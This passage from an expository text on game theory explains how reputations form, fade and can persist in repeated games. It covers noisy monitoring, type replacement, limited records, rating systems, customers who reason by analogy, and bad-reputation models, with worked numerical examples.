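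Mailath and Samuelson give a newer proof by Gossner, which applies the argument behind the payoff floor to the normal type instead of the commitment type. Customers' forecast is an average of what they expect from each type, weighted by the types' probabilities. Because the normal type gets some weight, customers' total expected error in forecasting a normal firm's signals is at most −log(1 − μ), where μ is the starting reputation. For a starting reputation of one half, this limit is 0.69. If the reputation is not tiny and the forecast is well below what the commitment type would produce, the forecast must also differ from what the normal firm really produces, and each such period adds to the total error. With the poorest signals, there are therefore on average at most about 312 periods in which the reputation is 0.2 or more and customers would still be willing to buy standard. After that,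 customers with substantial doubt about the type nearly always expect high effort, and the firm has the same temptation as before.

### One lapse with and without noise

Under perfect monitoring, a normal firm with a reputation of 1% can keep it forever. Customers can deter a fairly patient firm from slacking by threatening to buy standard forever after a single lapse, just as they could if its motives were known. Both types then always work hard, so customers never learn which type they face. A lapse would reveal a normal firm at once, since the commitment type never slacks.

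Under noise, no signal proves that the firm has slacked. Customers could still threaten to buy standard after a bad meal, but they would carry out the threat only if they expected low effort afterward. The commitment type never exerts low effort, so customers would again expect the two types to behave differently, and the signals would again let customers tell them apart.

Under Bayes' rule, a lapse does little damage to a normal firm's reputation once customers think well of the firm. The table starts from a reputation of 0.5 and uses the least informative signals. A lapse adds 1/3 to the probability of a bad meal, so on average it lowers the firm's reputation by a third of the gap between its reputation after a good meal and after a bad one.

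| How often customers expect a normal firm to slack | Reputation after a good meal | Reputation after a bad meal | Average cost of one lapse, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.667 | 0.333 | 11.1 |
| Half the time | 0.571 | 0.400 | 5.7 |
| 10% of the time | 0.513 | 0.476 | 1.2 |
| 1% of the time | 0.501 | 0.498 | 0.12 |

The immediate gain from slacking is 1 in every row, but the penalty for a lapse shrinks towards zero as customers' opinion of normal firms improves. Wolitzky adds that lapses may become infrequent but never stop, so they eventually wear the reputation away.

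### How fast a reputation wears away

Cripps and colleagues' theorem gives no speed, but a simple calculation gives a feel for it. Suppose that customers expect a normal firm to slack 10% of the time, and that it does. With the poorest signals, it serves good meals 63.3% of the time and the commitment type serves them 66.7% of the time. The natural measure here is the logarithm of the odds that the firm is the commitment type, because evidence from separate meals then simply adds up. A good meal raises the log odds by 0.051 and a bad meal lowers them by 0.095. The average change per period is

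0.633 × 0.051 − 0.367 × 0.095 ≈ −0.0025.

Evidence of 100 to 1 that the firm is normal lowers the log odds by log 100, or 4.6, which takes about 1,870 periods at this rate. That is about five years for a plumber with one new customer a day, and more than 150 years for a wedding planner with one a month.

The next table gives the same calculation for other signals and other rates of slacking.

| Chance of a good signal after high and low effort | Periods needed if a normal firm slacks half the time | If it slacks 10% of the time | If it slacks 1% of the time |
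|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 9 | 156 | 13,300 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 30 | 575 | 52,400 |
| 2/3 and 1/3 | 78 | 1,870 | 184,500 |

When a firm slacks a tenth as often, customers need up to a hundred times as long to detect it. Slacking less often makes the firm's signals differ less, on average, from those of a firm that never slacks, and the evidence in each signal grows roughly with the square of that difference.

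These figures assume a firm that slacks at a fixed rate, whereas in an equilibrium the rate would depend on the firm's reputation, its patience and the quality of the signals. At a reputation of 0.5 and an expected slacking rate of 10%, one lapse lowers the firm's reputation by about 13 percentage points with the clearest signals in the table, but by 1.2 with the poorest. A firm with clear signals therefore has much more reason not to slack, so the table probably overstates how quickly it would lose its reputation in practice.

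### How the loss fits with the payoff guarantee

The firm can be sure of nearly 2 even though customers are bound to learn that it is normal. The payoff floor and the fading of reputation are compatible because the two results take their limits in different orders. Fudenberg and Levine fixed the starting reputation and then made the firm more patient, counting its payoff from the first day. Cripps and colleagues fixed the firm's patience and asked what happens after a very long time.

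A firm that earns 2 in each of its first 5,000 periods and 1 in every period after that has an average discounted payoff of 1.993 from the start when δ = 0.999, because the periods after 5,000 carry less than 1% of the weight. Counted from period 5,001, its payoff is 1. Wolitzky makes the general point that the early periods, on the scale of 1/(1 − δ), or 1,000 here, determine almost the whole average payoff, so one can infer little from that payoff about what comes later.

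The same history would give a firm with δ = 0.9999 an average payoff of only 1.39. That firm's floor is 1.98 with the poorest signals and a starting reputation of 1%, so no equilibrium can produce that history. More patience postpones the loss but does not prevent it. If the firm's payoffs drop once from 2 to 1, the drop can come no earlier than about period 1,800 at δ = 0.999 and about period 41,000 at δ = 0.9999.

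Mailath and Samuelson describe the same process in terms of the reputation itself. Play after any history is again an equilibrium of the game with doubt, starting from the current reputation, so the floor applies in every period and falls as the reputation falls. With the poorest signals and δ = 0.999, the floor is 1.84 when the reputation is 1%, 1.51 when it is one in a million, and 1.02 when it is one in a trillion. At about one in two trillion, the floor drops below the 1 that the firm can always earn by slacking, so it no longer guarantees the firm anything extra. If a normal firm slacked 10% of the time, its reputation would take about 9,600 periods to fall from 1% to that level.

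A lucky run of good meals can lift a faded reputation, since every signal is always possible, but such recoveries become ever less likely. When the firm is normal, the odds customers assign to its being the commitment type are a martingale, which limits how far they are likely to rise. If a normal firm's reputation has fallen to one in 10,000, the chance of its ever returning to 1% is at most about 1%. Likewise, a normal firm that starts at 1% has at most about a 1% chance of ever persuading customers that it is more likely than not to be the commitment type. It can still earn nearly 2 for a long time, mostly because customers come to expect high effort from a normal firm.

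Customers can even learn a firm's type from other sources without removing the guarantee. Mailath and Samuelson report a result of this kind by Hu, who generalised earlier work by Wiseman. Customers observe effort perfectly, but in each period they also receive an independent hint about the firm's type, as they might from a trade magazine that is wrong with a fixed probability α. Hints about a normal firm lower the log odds of commitment at an average rate of

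ℓ = (1 − 2α) log((1 − α)/α)

per period. As in the counting argument, high effort that surprises a customer who bought standard at least doubles the reputation, which adds log 2 or more to the log odds. If the firm always works hard, such surprises can therefore happen in at most a share ℓ/log 2 of periods, since otherwise the reputation would pass 1. A very patient firm earns at least about 2 × (1 − ℓ/log 2). This is 1.77 if the magazine is wrong 40% of the time and 1.02 if it is wrong 30% of the time. If it is wrong less than about 22% of the time, the guarantee disappears.

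### What the firm has left

Once customers know that the firm is normal, it can rely only on threats that work when everyone knows its motives. Cripps and colleagues proved that play approaches an equilibrium of the game in which those motives are known. The firm's payoff is then at most the maximum for that game, which is 1.875 with signals of 0.9 and 0.1 but only 1 with the poorest signals. The firm therefore loses most in the long run where doubt about its type had helped it most.

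A firm whose reputation fades does not always end up in the worst outcome, but it can, even if it started well. Mailath and Samuelson note that with the poorest signals and a very patient firm, there is an equilibrium in which the firm's payoff from the start is above 1¾, yet with probability arbitrarily close to 1 it eventually slacks in every period while customers buy standard. Cripps and colleagues' general version of this result assumes that equilibrium payoffs behave smoothly as the starting reputation approaches zero. They conjectured that this assumption is unnecessary but could not prove it.

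### Where reputations need not fade

A reputation can last forever if the commitment action is part of an equilibrium of the one-shot game. For instance, if customers think the firm may be a type that always slacks, a normal firm can also slack in every period, and customers will never learn which type it is. Such a reputation doesn't help the firm, which expects to earn 1 without it.

Another exception is a type that works hard exactly half the time. Customers are then indifferent between the two products, so their best reply is not unique. If δ is greater than 1/(2(*p* − *q*)), where *p* and *q* are the chances of a good signal after high and low effort, there are equilibria in which the normal firm also works hard half the time in every period, whatever the record. Customers buy custom more often after a good signal than after a bad one, by just enough to make the firm indifferent between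 high and low effort. At *p* = 0.9, *q* = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the difference has to be about 69 percentage points. Customers learn nothing about the firm's type, since both types behave identically. The exception disappears if the type works hard 51% of the time, because custom is then the unique best reply and the firm's reputation must fade. It also never arises when *p* − *q* is 1/2 or less, because δ would have to be above 1.

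Perfect monitoring protects a reputation only if the commitment type always plays the same action. Suppose customers can see effort exactly, but the commitment type works hard three times in four at random. A lapse then doesn't prove which type the firm is, because both types sometimes slack, and the effort customers see is only a noisy signal of how likely the firm was to work hard. Cripps and colleagues' theorem therefore applies again. In the product-choice game, the firm could earn up to 2½ by imitating a type that randomizes, so the most profitable reputations are temporary even when customers see effort exactly.

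The proof also depends on discounting. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships*, note that a player who did not discount the future could lose a great deal from a tiny change in beliefs, because that change might affect play in the distant future. So such a player might still have a reason not to lapse. All these results also assume that the player's type never changes.

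### When the firm cannot tell what others believe

In the original theorem, the firm can work out its reputation because its customers rely on a public record. But two firms that deal with each other for years may each draw conclusions from market prices, and what one firm can infer from a price depends on its own earlier output, which the other cannot see. Each firm's beliefs are then private, so the other does not know when its own reputation is secure enough for a lapse to do almost no damage.

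*Disappearing Private Reputations* proves that reputations fade here too, even when the counterpart is also long-lived. It adds the condition that each player can identify the other's actions from signals. If a counterpart's private experience leads it to act as if it were convinced of something important about the player, the continuing signals from that conduct eventually convince the player that the counterpart has had such an experience. The player then knows that it can lapse safely, and the rest of the argument holds.

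The same paper shows that there is a limit, common to all equilibria, on how long reputations last. For any small tolerance, such as 1%, there is a single date after which a normal player's reputation stays below 1% with a probability above 99% in every equilibrium. If no such date existed, there would be equilibria with longer and longer reputations, and their limit would be an equilibrium with a permanent one, which the theorem excludes. This argument proves that the date exists but does not determine when it is. A similar result holds for games of finite length, provided they are long enough.

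### Who bears the loss

A firm choosing its strategy on the first day cares little about losing its reputation in the far future, but the loss matters a great deal to the customers who come after it. If the firm works hard 90% of the time while its reputation holds, each early customer who buys custom gets 2.7 on average. With the poorest signals, customers who come after the reputation has gone get 1. Cripps and colleagues observe that short-lived players may therefore care about their place in the queue. A payoff floor for the firm does not protect late customers, and a regulator who weighed all customers equally would care mostly about the long run.

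The long run also matters to anyone studying a relationship that is already under way. Economists rarely know when a firm and its market began dealing with each other, so a guarantee measured from the first day may not apply to the firm in question. Customers might still be unsure of the type of a firm with a long record, or they might have worked it out years ago. Yet people do seem to rely on reputations in very old relationships. Cripps and colleagues concluded that a model of lasting reputations needs some process that keeps renewing uncertainty about the player's type.

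## The view that reputations last when doubt is renewed

A reputation fades under noise because customers who follow Bayes' rule and see informative signals indefinitely eventually learn any fixed fact, including the firm's type. Mailath and Samuelson classify models of lasting reputation by which of these conditions they relax. In some models the firm's type can change, so there is no fixed fact to learn. In others customers see only a short record or a coarse rating, so evidence does not accumulate. In one model customers have a mistaken picture of how a normal firm behaves, and more data does not correct it.

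### A firm that may change hands

A diner who has a bad meal at a favourite restaurant may suspect that the chef has left, rather than decide that all her earlier meals were lucky. A shop can change its owner, or an AI agent its underlying model, without customers noticing. Economists call this type replacement. In each period there is a small chance that someone new, with a newly drawn type, takes the long-lived player's place, and customers do not see the change.

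Replacement can help a reputation last because it makes old evidence stale. Customers never finish learning about the firm, so it always has something left to prove. Mailath and Samuelson trace the idea to earlier work, including Holmström's in 1982, in which the long-lived player's type drifts at random. In their 2001 model, a competent firm wants to show that it is not an inept one that always makes low effort. Customers pay what they expect a meal to be worth, where a good meal is worth 1 and a bad one 0. Each customer knows only her own meals, so customers cannot punish the firm together.

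If these customers become certain that the firm is competent, another meal cannot change their minds or the price, so the firm has no reason to work. If instead the firm changes hands 1% of the time and half of the new owners are inept, customers can never be more than 99.5% sure of competence. Even at that level, with the poorest signals (2/3 and 1/3), a good meal raises the next price by about 0.0025 compared with a bad one. This reward is small but never disappears, so the firm always has a reason to work if effort costs it little enough.

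Replacement can also destroy incentives that work without it, such as customers' threat to buy standard forever after one visible lapse. Suppose customers expect a normal firm to slack forever after a lapse. If the firm may change hands, they will take one period of high effort as proof that a commitment type has arrived and buy custom again. A normal firm could therefore cheat, work hard once and win them back.

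Mailath and Samuelson adapt an equilibrium from Phelan's work in which a cycle replaces this threat. Suppose the firm changes hands 1% of the time and one newcomer in five is a commitment type. A lapse proves that the firm was normal, so it can now be a commitment type only if it has since changed hands, and its reputation drops to 0.2%. A normal firm then works hard just often enough to keep the overall chance of high effort at one half, where customers are indifferent between the two products. Each period of high effort roughly doubles the reputation, to 0.6%, 1.4%, 2.9% and so on, until the eighth in a row lifts it from 48% to 95%. A normal firm that gets this far is certain to slack, and its reputation returns to 0.2%.

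While the firm's reputation is climbing, customers put the chance of a lapse at one half in every period, whether the firm has had one good period or seven in a row. At δ = 0.9, customers buy the custom product 44% of the time right after a lapse and always after high effort, which makes the normal firm willing to mix between high effort and lapsing. The firm earns 2 from any point that follows high effort and 1.88 from any point that follows a lapse. Its reputation never settles at zero, though customers don't trust it for long.

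### A floor after every history

The cycle is one equilibrium of a game in which customers see effort exactly. In *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012) covered noisy signals and every Nash equilibrium. They derived two lower bounds on the normal firm's payoff. The first holds from the first day, like Gossner's earlier bound, and the second holds after any history that can occur, however bad the firm's record.

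Write ρ for the chance of replacement in each period and μ for the share of commitment types among newcomers. Gossner's cap on customers' total forecasting error was −log μ, from the chance that the firm started as a commitment type. With replacement, that type must also have stayed in place throughout. The chance of that shrinks by a factor of 1 − ρ each period, so the cap grows by −log(1 − ρ) per period, or about ρ. The discounted average error of customers who face constant high effort is then at most

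*E* = (1 − δ) × (−log μ) − log(1 − ρ),

and the floor from the first day is 2 − 2*E* / (critical entropy), as in Gossner's formula.

To get the floor after an arbitrary history, one asks how low the firm's reputation can fall. Whatever customers have concluded about yesterday's firm, there is a chance ρ that it changed hands overnight and a chance μ that the newcomer is a commitment type. The reputation is therefore at least ρμ at the start of every period. Putting ρμ in place of μ gives

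*E* = (1 − δ) × (−log(ρμ)) − log(1 − ρ).

For the poorest signals, the critical entropy is 0.0566. If μ = 1%, ρ = 1 in 100,000 and δ = 0.999, then ρμ is one in ten million, −log(ρμ) is 16.1, and *E* is 0.0161 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.0161. The floor is 2 − 2 × 0.0161/0.0566 ≈ 1.43. The table repeats the calculation for rarer replacements and a more patient firm. Its values of δ already include how much the firm discounts future earnings because it may be replaced.

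| Chance of replacement per period | Lowest possible reputation | Floor after any history, δ = 0.999 | Floor after any history, δ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1.43 | 1.94 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion | 1.27 | 1.93 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion | 1.11 | 1.91 |
| Never | 0 | None | None |

Replacement can matter even when it is very rare. Wolitzky explains that the floor falls only very slowly as replacement becomes rarer, because it depends on ρ through its logarithm. Making replacement a hundred times rarer adds only 4.6 to −log(ρμ), and this increase is then multiplied by 1 − δ, which is small when the firm is patient. At δ = 0.999, the floor stays above 1, the payoff the firm can earn by slacking, as long as replacement happens more than about once in 20 billion periods.

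Frequent replacement is also a problem, because new firms add to customers' errors as fast as customers learn. With the poorest signals, a replacement chance of 5.5% per period makes −log(1 − ρ) as large as the critical entropy, and the floor on the firm's payoff disappears however patient the firm is. If the chance is fixed at 1%, the floor cannot rise above about 1.65. In an infinitely repeated chain-store game with a fixed chance of replacement, some equilibria also give the store less than its commitment payoff at every discount factor.

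The floor approaches the full commitment payoff only if, as the firm becomes more patient, replacement becomes rare at a rate that makes (1 − δ) × log ρ tend to zero. Ekmekci and colleagues point out that this happens when the game is played very often. If a firm meets its customers daily instead of monthly, the weight it loses between customers (1 − δ) and the chance that it changes hands between customers (ρ) both fall to about a thirtieth. The product tends to zero because log ρ grows in size much more slowly than 1 − δ shrinks.

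Suppose the plumber and the wedding planner from the section on the payoff guarantee each give next year's earnings 95% of the weight of this year's. Each business changes hands about once in ten years without customers seeing it, and the owners don't care what happens after they leave. With the poorest signals and a 1% share of commitment types, a plumber with one new customer a day is guaranteed about 1.80 per customer after any history. For a wedding planner with one new customer a month, the formula gives a negative number, so the planner is guaranteed only the 1 per customer from slacking openly.

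This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that customers do not see when a firm changes owners. If they did, they would start afresh with each owner and gradually learn that owner's type, and the theorem of Cripps and colleagues would apply again within a long tenure. The second is that newcomers are sometimes commitment types. If every newcomer is normal, ρμ is zero and there is no floor, so a lasting reputation depends on a steady supply of firms that really cannot cheat, or at least on customers believing that there is one.

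### A record of only the last few periods

Customers can also stay in doubt because they no longer see old evidence. Liu (2011) studied a market where customers pay to look up a firm's past in *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics*, and Mailath and Samuelson give a simple example of the idea in the product-choice game. Each customer sees exactly what the firm did in the previous period and nothing earlier. The firm is either normal or a commitment type that always works hard. For simplicity, they assume that the initial probability of the commitment type is at least one half. Liu does not need this assumption.

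The example has an equilibrium whenever δ is above one half. At δ = 0.9 it looks like this.

| What the customer sees | Customer buys custom | A normal firm works hard | Normal firm's payoff from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| High effort last period, or no record yet | Always | Never | 2 |
| Low effort last period | 44% of the time | Half the time | 1.89 |

A customer who sees low effort knows that she faces a normal firm. She is still willing to buy custom, because a normal firm in this position works hard half the time to repair its record. She buys custom 44% of the time, which makes the firm indifferent between working and slacking. In general this probability is (2δ − 1)/(2δ). If the firm slacks, it earns 2 × 0.444 + 1 = 1.89 today and is in the same position tomorrow, so its discounted average payoff is 1.89. If it works, it earns 0.89 today and moves to a position worth 2, for the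 same average of 0.1 × 0.89 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.89.

A customer who sees high effort cannot tell whether she is facing a commitment type or a normal firm that has just repaired its record. She buys the custom product because a commitment type is likely enough, but a normal firm then slacks at once. Over time, a normal firm exerts high effort in a third of periods on average, the lowest share that Li and Pei found possible for a patient firm in the ordinary game.

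A lapse proves that a firm is normal, but only one customer sees this evidence before it is lost, so nobody in this market learns anything lasting.

In Liu's market, customers decide how many past periods to pay for. The opportunistic firm builds its reputation until its last lapse is further back than any customer will look, and then exploits customers who trust it. Liu (2006), an earlier version of the paper, covers a wide class of reputation games and several cost structures and finds that in every equilibrium the player repeatedly builds its reputation and exploits it. This rules out equilibria in which the firm stops cheating for good or gives up on its reputation. Customers in that version choose at random how much of the record to buy, but their decision is certain once they have read it.

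In Liu and Skrzypacz's *Limited records and reputation bubbles* (2014), customers see the firm's conduct over the last *K* periods for free. Each customer chooses how much to trust the firm, and the firm chooses how much to exploit her. The more she trusts it, the more it gains from exploiting her. In the equilibria they studied, a normal firm either copies the commitment type or exploits its customer fully. Trust depends only on how long ago the firm last exploited a customer. It rises each period by just enough to keep the firm indifferent between waiting and cheating. After *K* periods without exploitation, the firm cheats and the cycle starts again.

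If *K* = 10, for example, the customer in period 11 can still see a lapse in period 1, but the customer in period 12 sees only periods 2 to 11. The customers in periods 2 to 11 therefore know that the firm is normal, yet their trust grows. Each of them expects the firm to behave well with some probability, because a clean record is valuable to it. Liu and Skrzypacz call this a reputation bubble. The informed customers gain from the good behaviour that the bubble produces, but the bubble harms the uninformed customer who arrives when the record has just become clean.

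If *K* exceeds a certain finite length, the payoff of a very patient firm approaches its commitment payoff after every history. Liu and Skrzypacz stress that their results apply uniformly over time, so economists can use them to study relationships whose beginnings nobody remembers.

The record can also be too short, or fade too quickly, to motivate the firm at all. *Essays on reputation and repeated games*, a thesis, considers customers who hear about past periods at random, as in word of mouth, and are less likely to hear about older ones. If the chance of hearing about a period fades faster than a fairly lax threshold, the long-lived player does whatever is best for it in the current period, every period. Forgetting can therefore sustain a reputation by renewing doubt only if customers remember a lapse long enough to deter it and then lose sight of it.

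### Ratings that hide the record

In those models, the record shortens by itself or because customers will not pay to see more of it. A platform can also limit what customers see by choosing what to show. In *Sustainable reputations with rating systems*, Ekmekci (2011) added a rating agency between the firm and its customers in the noisy product-choice game, with consumer reports and online auctions such as eBay in mind. The agency sees every signal and, each period, follows a fixed rule to announce one of a finite number of ratings. Customers see only the latest rating.

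In the equilibrium Mailath and Samuelson describe, customers buy the custom product when the firm's rating is high. They buy the standard product when it is low, which means the firm is being punished. A normal firm works hard to avoid a low rating, and punishments are rare. Customers who see a high rating cannot tell the commitment type from a normal firm in good standing, so their doubt about the firm's type persists, though full records would gradually remove it. A patient normal firm earns nearly its commitment payoff after every history.

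Ekmekci also proved that if everyone knows the firm's motives, no rating system can raise its payoff above the most it could reach with open records, which is 1 when signals are poorest. The agency helps only by preserving customers' initial doubt about the firm's type. If customers think the firm might be the type it would most like to copy, and that type mixes high and low effort, ratings can keep the firm's payoff permanently above the maximum it could reach if its motives were known.

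His result shows that some rating system has an equilibrium that is good for the firm. It leaves open whether firms and customers would settle on that equilibrium, and whether a platform using a different rule, such as an average of all past stars, would do as well.

Erasing old records can help even when sellers cannot choose their quality. In *Memory and Markets*, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo let each seller's quality change at random over time while buyers leave feedback. When average quality is low, the market always breaks down if records are kept forever. Buyers expect a seller with one bad report to be worse than the already low average, so they will not pay enough to cover the seller's costs. The seller then makes no sales and gets no new feedback, so buyers don't find out if the seller's quality recovers. Every seller eventually gets a bad report, so trade stops.

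Deleting records at the right time keeps the market open. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo found that welfare is highest when good reports disappear quickly and bad ones stay for a long but limited time. Their model also has changing types and a limited record, but the agency hides old records because they no longer describe the current type, whereas in Ekmekci's market it hides them so that buyers keep trusting a firm that may be imitating a better one.

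### Customers who assume steady conduct

In *Reputation with Analogical Reasoning*, Jehiel and Samuelson (2011) kept the firm's type fixed and let customers see every past action exactly, but changed the customers' theory of the firm. Customers believe that each type, including the normal one, works hard with a fixed probability in every period. They have the right average for each type, perhaps from records of earlier firms, but do not know that a normal firm varies its effort with its circumstances. They use Bayes' rule correctly to update their beliefs about the firm's type, given this mistaken theory.

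Such a customer needs to know only how many times the firm has worked hard and how many times it has slacked, not in what order. She buys custom if the number of high efforts is large enough given the number of lapses. Suppose that some commitment types work hard more than half the time and others less than half the time. A patient normal firm then goes through an opening phase in which its behavior depends on what customers would buy if they were sure they faced some commitment type. If they would buy standard, the firm starts by working hard to build a reputation. If they would buy custom, it starts by slacking and uses up a good reputation it did not have to earn.

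After that the firm manipulates its customers indefinitely. It slacks whenever the count leaves room for another lapse and works hard whenever one more would lead the next customer to buy standard. Every customer therefore buys custom but is close to indifferent. Even with unlimited data, customers may never learn that the firm is normal. The firm works hard about half the time, and its payoff approaches 2½, the most it could earn by committing to a lottery over effort levels. This holds even if customers have never considered a commitment type that behaves this way. Jehiel and Samuelson note that the firm would earn the same payoff against customers who simply respond to its past frequency of high effort.

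In other games the long-lived player can do better than any commitment would allow. Their example is a tax authority facing taxpayers who each decide once whether to cheat. The payoffs are below, with the authority's listed first.

| | Taxpayer cheats | Taxpayer is honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority audits** | 4, −2 | 3, −1 |
| **Authority does not audit** | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |

In the one-shot equilibrium, the authority audits 80% of the time and earns 3.2. Commitment does not raise this payoff, because taxpayers are honest only if the authority audits at least 80% of the time, and it then earns at most 3.2. Against taxpayers who look only at past frequencies, a patient authority still audits about 80% of the time, but it earns nearly 4 by auditing when the record has just led the taxpayer to cheat and not when the record has led the taxpayer to be honest. Taxpayers' average payoff falls from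 −0.8 in the one-shot equilibrium to about −1.6.

This kind of reputation lasts only while nobody compares the timing of the firm's lapses with the state of its record. Anyone who did would notice that the firm slacks exactly when its record is strong enough for a lapse to do little harm. Someone could easily discover this in a market with many customers and a public record, so the assumption that nobody will seems safer where people see only summary figures, such as an audit rate or a percentage of good reviews.

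### Who gains from lasting doubt

The payoff guarantee covered every equilibrium, but Mailath and Samuelson observe that work on lasting reputations has shifted towards describing particular equilibria in which a reputation persists. Showing that a good equilibrium exists is a weaker result than showing that a firm must do well in all of them, since the players may have settled on another. The main exception is Ekmekci and colleagues' lower bound on payoffs, which holds in every equilibrium. It also changes the original setting least, since customers still have full records and reason correctly.

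A firm's payoff is also a poor guide to its customers' payoffs. The table gives the customers' average payoff when the firm is in fact normal. For comparison, they average 1 with no reputation in the market and 3 with constant high effort.

| Why doubt lasts | What the result covers | Average payoff of a normal firm's customers |
|---|---|---|
| Firm may change hands, noisy signals | Every equilibrium | Not determined |
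| Firm may change hands, effort visible | One equilibrium | About 1.5 in the example above |
| Customers see only the last action | One equilibrium | 1 |
| Agency shows only the latest rating | One equilibrium under a chosen rating rule | Depends on the rule |
| Customers assume steady conduct | Every equilibrium in games with two actions each | About 1.5 if the firm is patient |

The starkest figure is the average customer payoff of 1 under the last-action record. A customer who arrives after low effort gets 1.5, because the firm then works hard half the time. A customer who arrives after high effort buys the custom product, but the firm slacks and she gets 0. One customer in three arrives after high effort, so the average is exactly 1, the same as if customers had always known that the firm was normal. The firm earns about 2 instead of 1. Its lasting reputation shifts payoffs from trusting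 customers to wary ones and leaves customers no better off on average.

Customers who reason correctly get at least 1 on average across all firms, because they can always buy standard. A customer buys custom only if she thinks the chance of high effort is at least one half, so she expects at least 1.5. That expectation averages over commitment types, who treat her well, and normal firms, who may be waiting to exploit her. Taxpayers lack even this protection, because their beliefs about when the authority will audit are wrong.

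With noisy signals and replacement, how hard the firm works remains an open question. If the firm is guaranteed a payoff of nearly 2 after every history, many customers must be buying the custom product even in the distant future. But that guarantee does not determine the firm's effort, and Li and Pei's result is a reason not to infer effort from payoffs.

Besides the rating system that keeps the seller near its commitment payoff, Ekmekci constructed finite rating systems that raise the payoffs of almost all buyers and lower the seller's. A platform that hides part of the record can therefore do so to benefit either buyers or sellers, and one that earns its income from sellers' fees has a reason to favour sellers.

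## The view that a record may fail to persuade at all

A patient firm secures its payoff guarantee by working hard until customers have seen enough to trust it. This assumes that the firm produces evidence even while customers distrust it, that customers can tell from the evidence what the firm did, that they read the signals correctly, and that they act only on what they expect today. If any of these assumptions fails, a firm can earn little from the first day onward, however patient it is.

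### Customers who stay away learn nothing

In the product-choice game, a sceptical customer still buys the standard product, and later customers learn how it turned out. In the purchase game that Mailath and Samuelson describe, the customer decides whether to buy before the firm chooses its effort, and a sceptical customer buys nothing.

| | Customer buys | Customer stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
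| **Low effort** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A customer buys if she thinks the probability of high effort is at least one half, so the firm's commitment payoff is 1. Customers see exactly how much effort went into every past sale, but a firm that has sold nothing has no record. Fudenberg and Levine found that such a game can have an equilibrium in which nobody ever buys and the firm earns 0, even though customers assign some probability to the firm being the commitment type.

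Suppose the firm's reputation is 1% and customers expect a normal firm to slack on its first sale. Each customer then puts the chance of high effort at 1% and doesn't buy. The next customer is in the same position, so the firm never makes a sale. The customers' expectation is reasonable. If someone bought by mistake, a normal firm could slack once for a payoff of 2 and reveal its motives. Customers could then buy for as long as it worked hard afterwards, which would earn it 1 per sale. Working hard on the first sale too would earn it only 1 throughout. Gossner's argument doesn't rule out this outcome, because customers who correctly predict that there will be no sale make no forecasting error.

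A few customers who buy regardless would solve the problem. Suppose one in a hundred does. By the counting argument, a firm that always works hard then waits for at most six of these sales, which take about 600 periods on average. The floor on its payoff is 0.57 at δ = 0.999 and 0.94 at δ = 0.9999.

In *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020), customers see earlier customers' choices and can also receive a private signal of the firm's current action before they buy. If some of these signals are strong enough to overcome any degree of doubt, a patient firm secures its commitment payoff even when nobody sees its past actions. Customers then learn from one another's choices at a speed that doesn't depend on the firm's discount factor. If the signals' strength is limited, the firm is no longer guaranteed this payoff.

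### An honest expert who fears looking dishonest

Customers can also leave because a firm tries too hard to look good. Mailath and Samuelson present a result by Ely and Välimäki about an expert whose customers cannot judge what they need. For example, suppose only a surgeon can tell whether a patient needs an operation or a tablet, and half of all patients need an operation. The surgeon and the patient both get 1 if the treatment is right, −2 if it is wrong, and 0 if the patient stays away. Later patients see which treatment the surgeon gave but not whether it was right.

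The surgeon and the patients want the same thing, so if patients are sure the surgeon is honest, there is an equilibrium in which every patient comes and gets the right treatment. Now suppose patients think there is a small chance that the surgeon is a bad type who operates on everyone. If an honest surgeon always gives the right treatment, a patient who puts the chance of the bad type at *m* expects a payoff of 1 − 1.5*m* from a visit, and she goes if *m* is at most two thirds. Each operation doubles the odds that the surgeon is the bad type, because an honest surgeon operates only half the time.

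Once *m* is above one half, another operation would push it above two thirds and end the surgeon's career. If the next patient needs an operation, an honest surgeon who operates earns 1 today and nothing afterwards. Prescribing a tablet instead means losing 2 today, but it proves that the surgeon is honest, since the bad type never prescribes one. If patients always visit a surgeon they know to be honest, the surgeon does better by prescribing the tablet whenever δ is above three quarters.

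Patients can work this out, and since a surgeon who gives everyone a tablet is worth −0.5 to them, they stay away as soon as *m* exceeds one half. That lowers the limit from two thirds to one half, and the same reasoning then lowers it to one third, one fifth, one ninth and so on. If the initial chance of the bad type is 1%, the limit falls below that after eight steps, and no patient ever comes. A little doubt about the surgeon's type therefore reduces the most the surgeon can earn from 1 to 0, whereas in the product-choice game a little doubt about the firm's type raised the least it could earn.

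*Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2024) notes that Ely, Fudenberg and Levine could not restore the commitment payoff even after adding good types to the model, so that patients might think the surgeon always gives the right treatment. For Mailath and Samuelson, the crucial question is whether a firm about to lose its customers becomes more or less useful to them. A restaurant in that position cooks better meals, but the surgeon avoids operations that patients need. The problem also depends on patients not learning which operations were necessary. If they later found out, a necessary operation would not count against the surgeon, because both types would have performed it.

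### A record of what was done but not why

A record that shows actions but not the reasons for them can mislead even when nobody can opt out. Luo and Wolitzky give the example of a state that faces a new neighbour each period, who chooses whether to attack. The state then gets a private signal, either an alarm or no alarm, that is correct, say, 90% of the time, and chooses whether to fight. Later neighbours see when the state fought but not the alarms.

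The table gives payoffs that fit their assumptions. The state's payoff from fighting without an alarm is *x*, which lies between 0 and 1.

| | State fights | State holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Neighbour's payoff if peaceful** | −0.5 | 1 |
| **Neighbour's payoff if it attacks** | 0 | 1.5 |
| **State's payoff without an alarm** | *x* | 1 |
| **State's payoff after an alarm** | 0 | 0.3 |

The state's best commitment is to fight whenever there is an alarm and never otherwise. A neighbour that is sure of this expects 0.85 from peace and 0.15 from an attack, so it stays peaceful and the state earns 0.9 on average.

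But if the neighbours do attack, a state that follows this rule fights 90% of the time, as does a state that ignores its alarms and fights at random nine times in ten. Against the second state, a neighbour expects −0.35 from peace and 0.15 from an attack. Neighbours who believe they face such a state will keep attacking, and they will see nothing in the record that contradicts their belief. The general payoff guarantee for the state is only 0.1 here.

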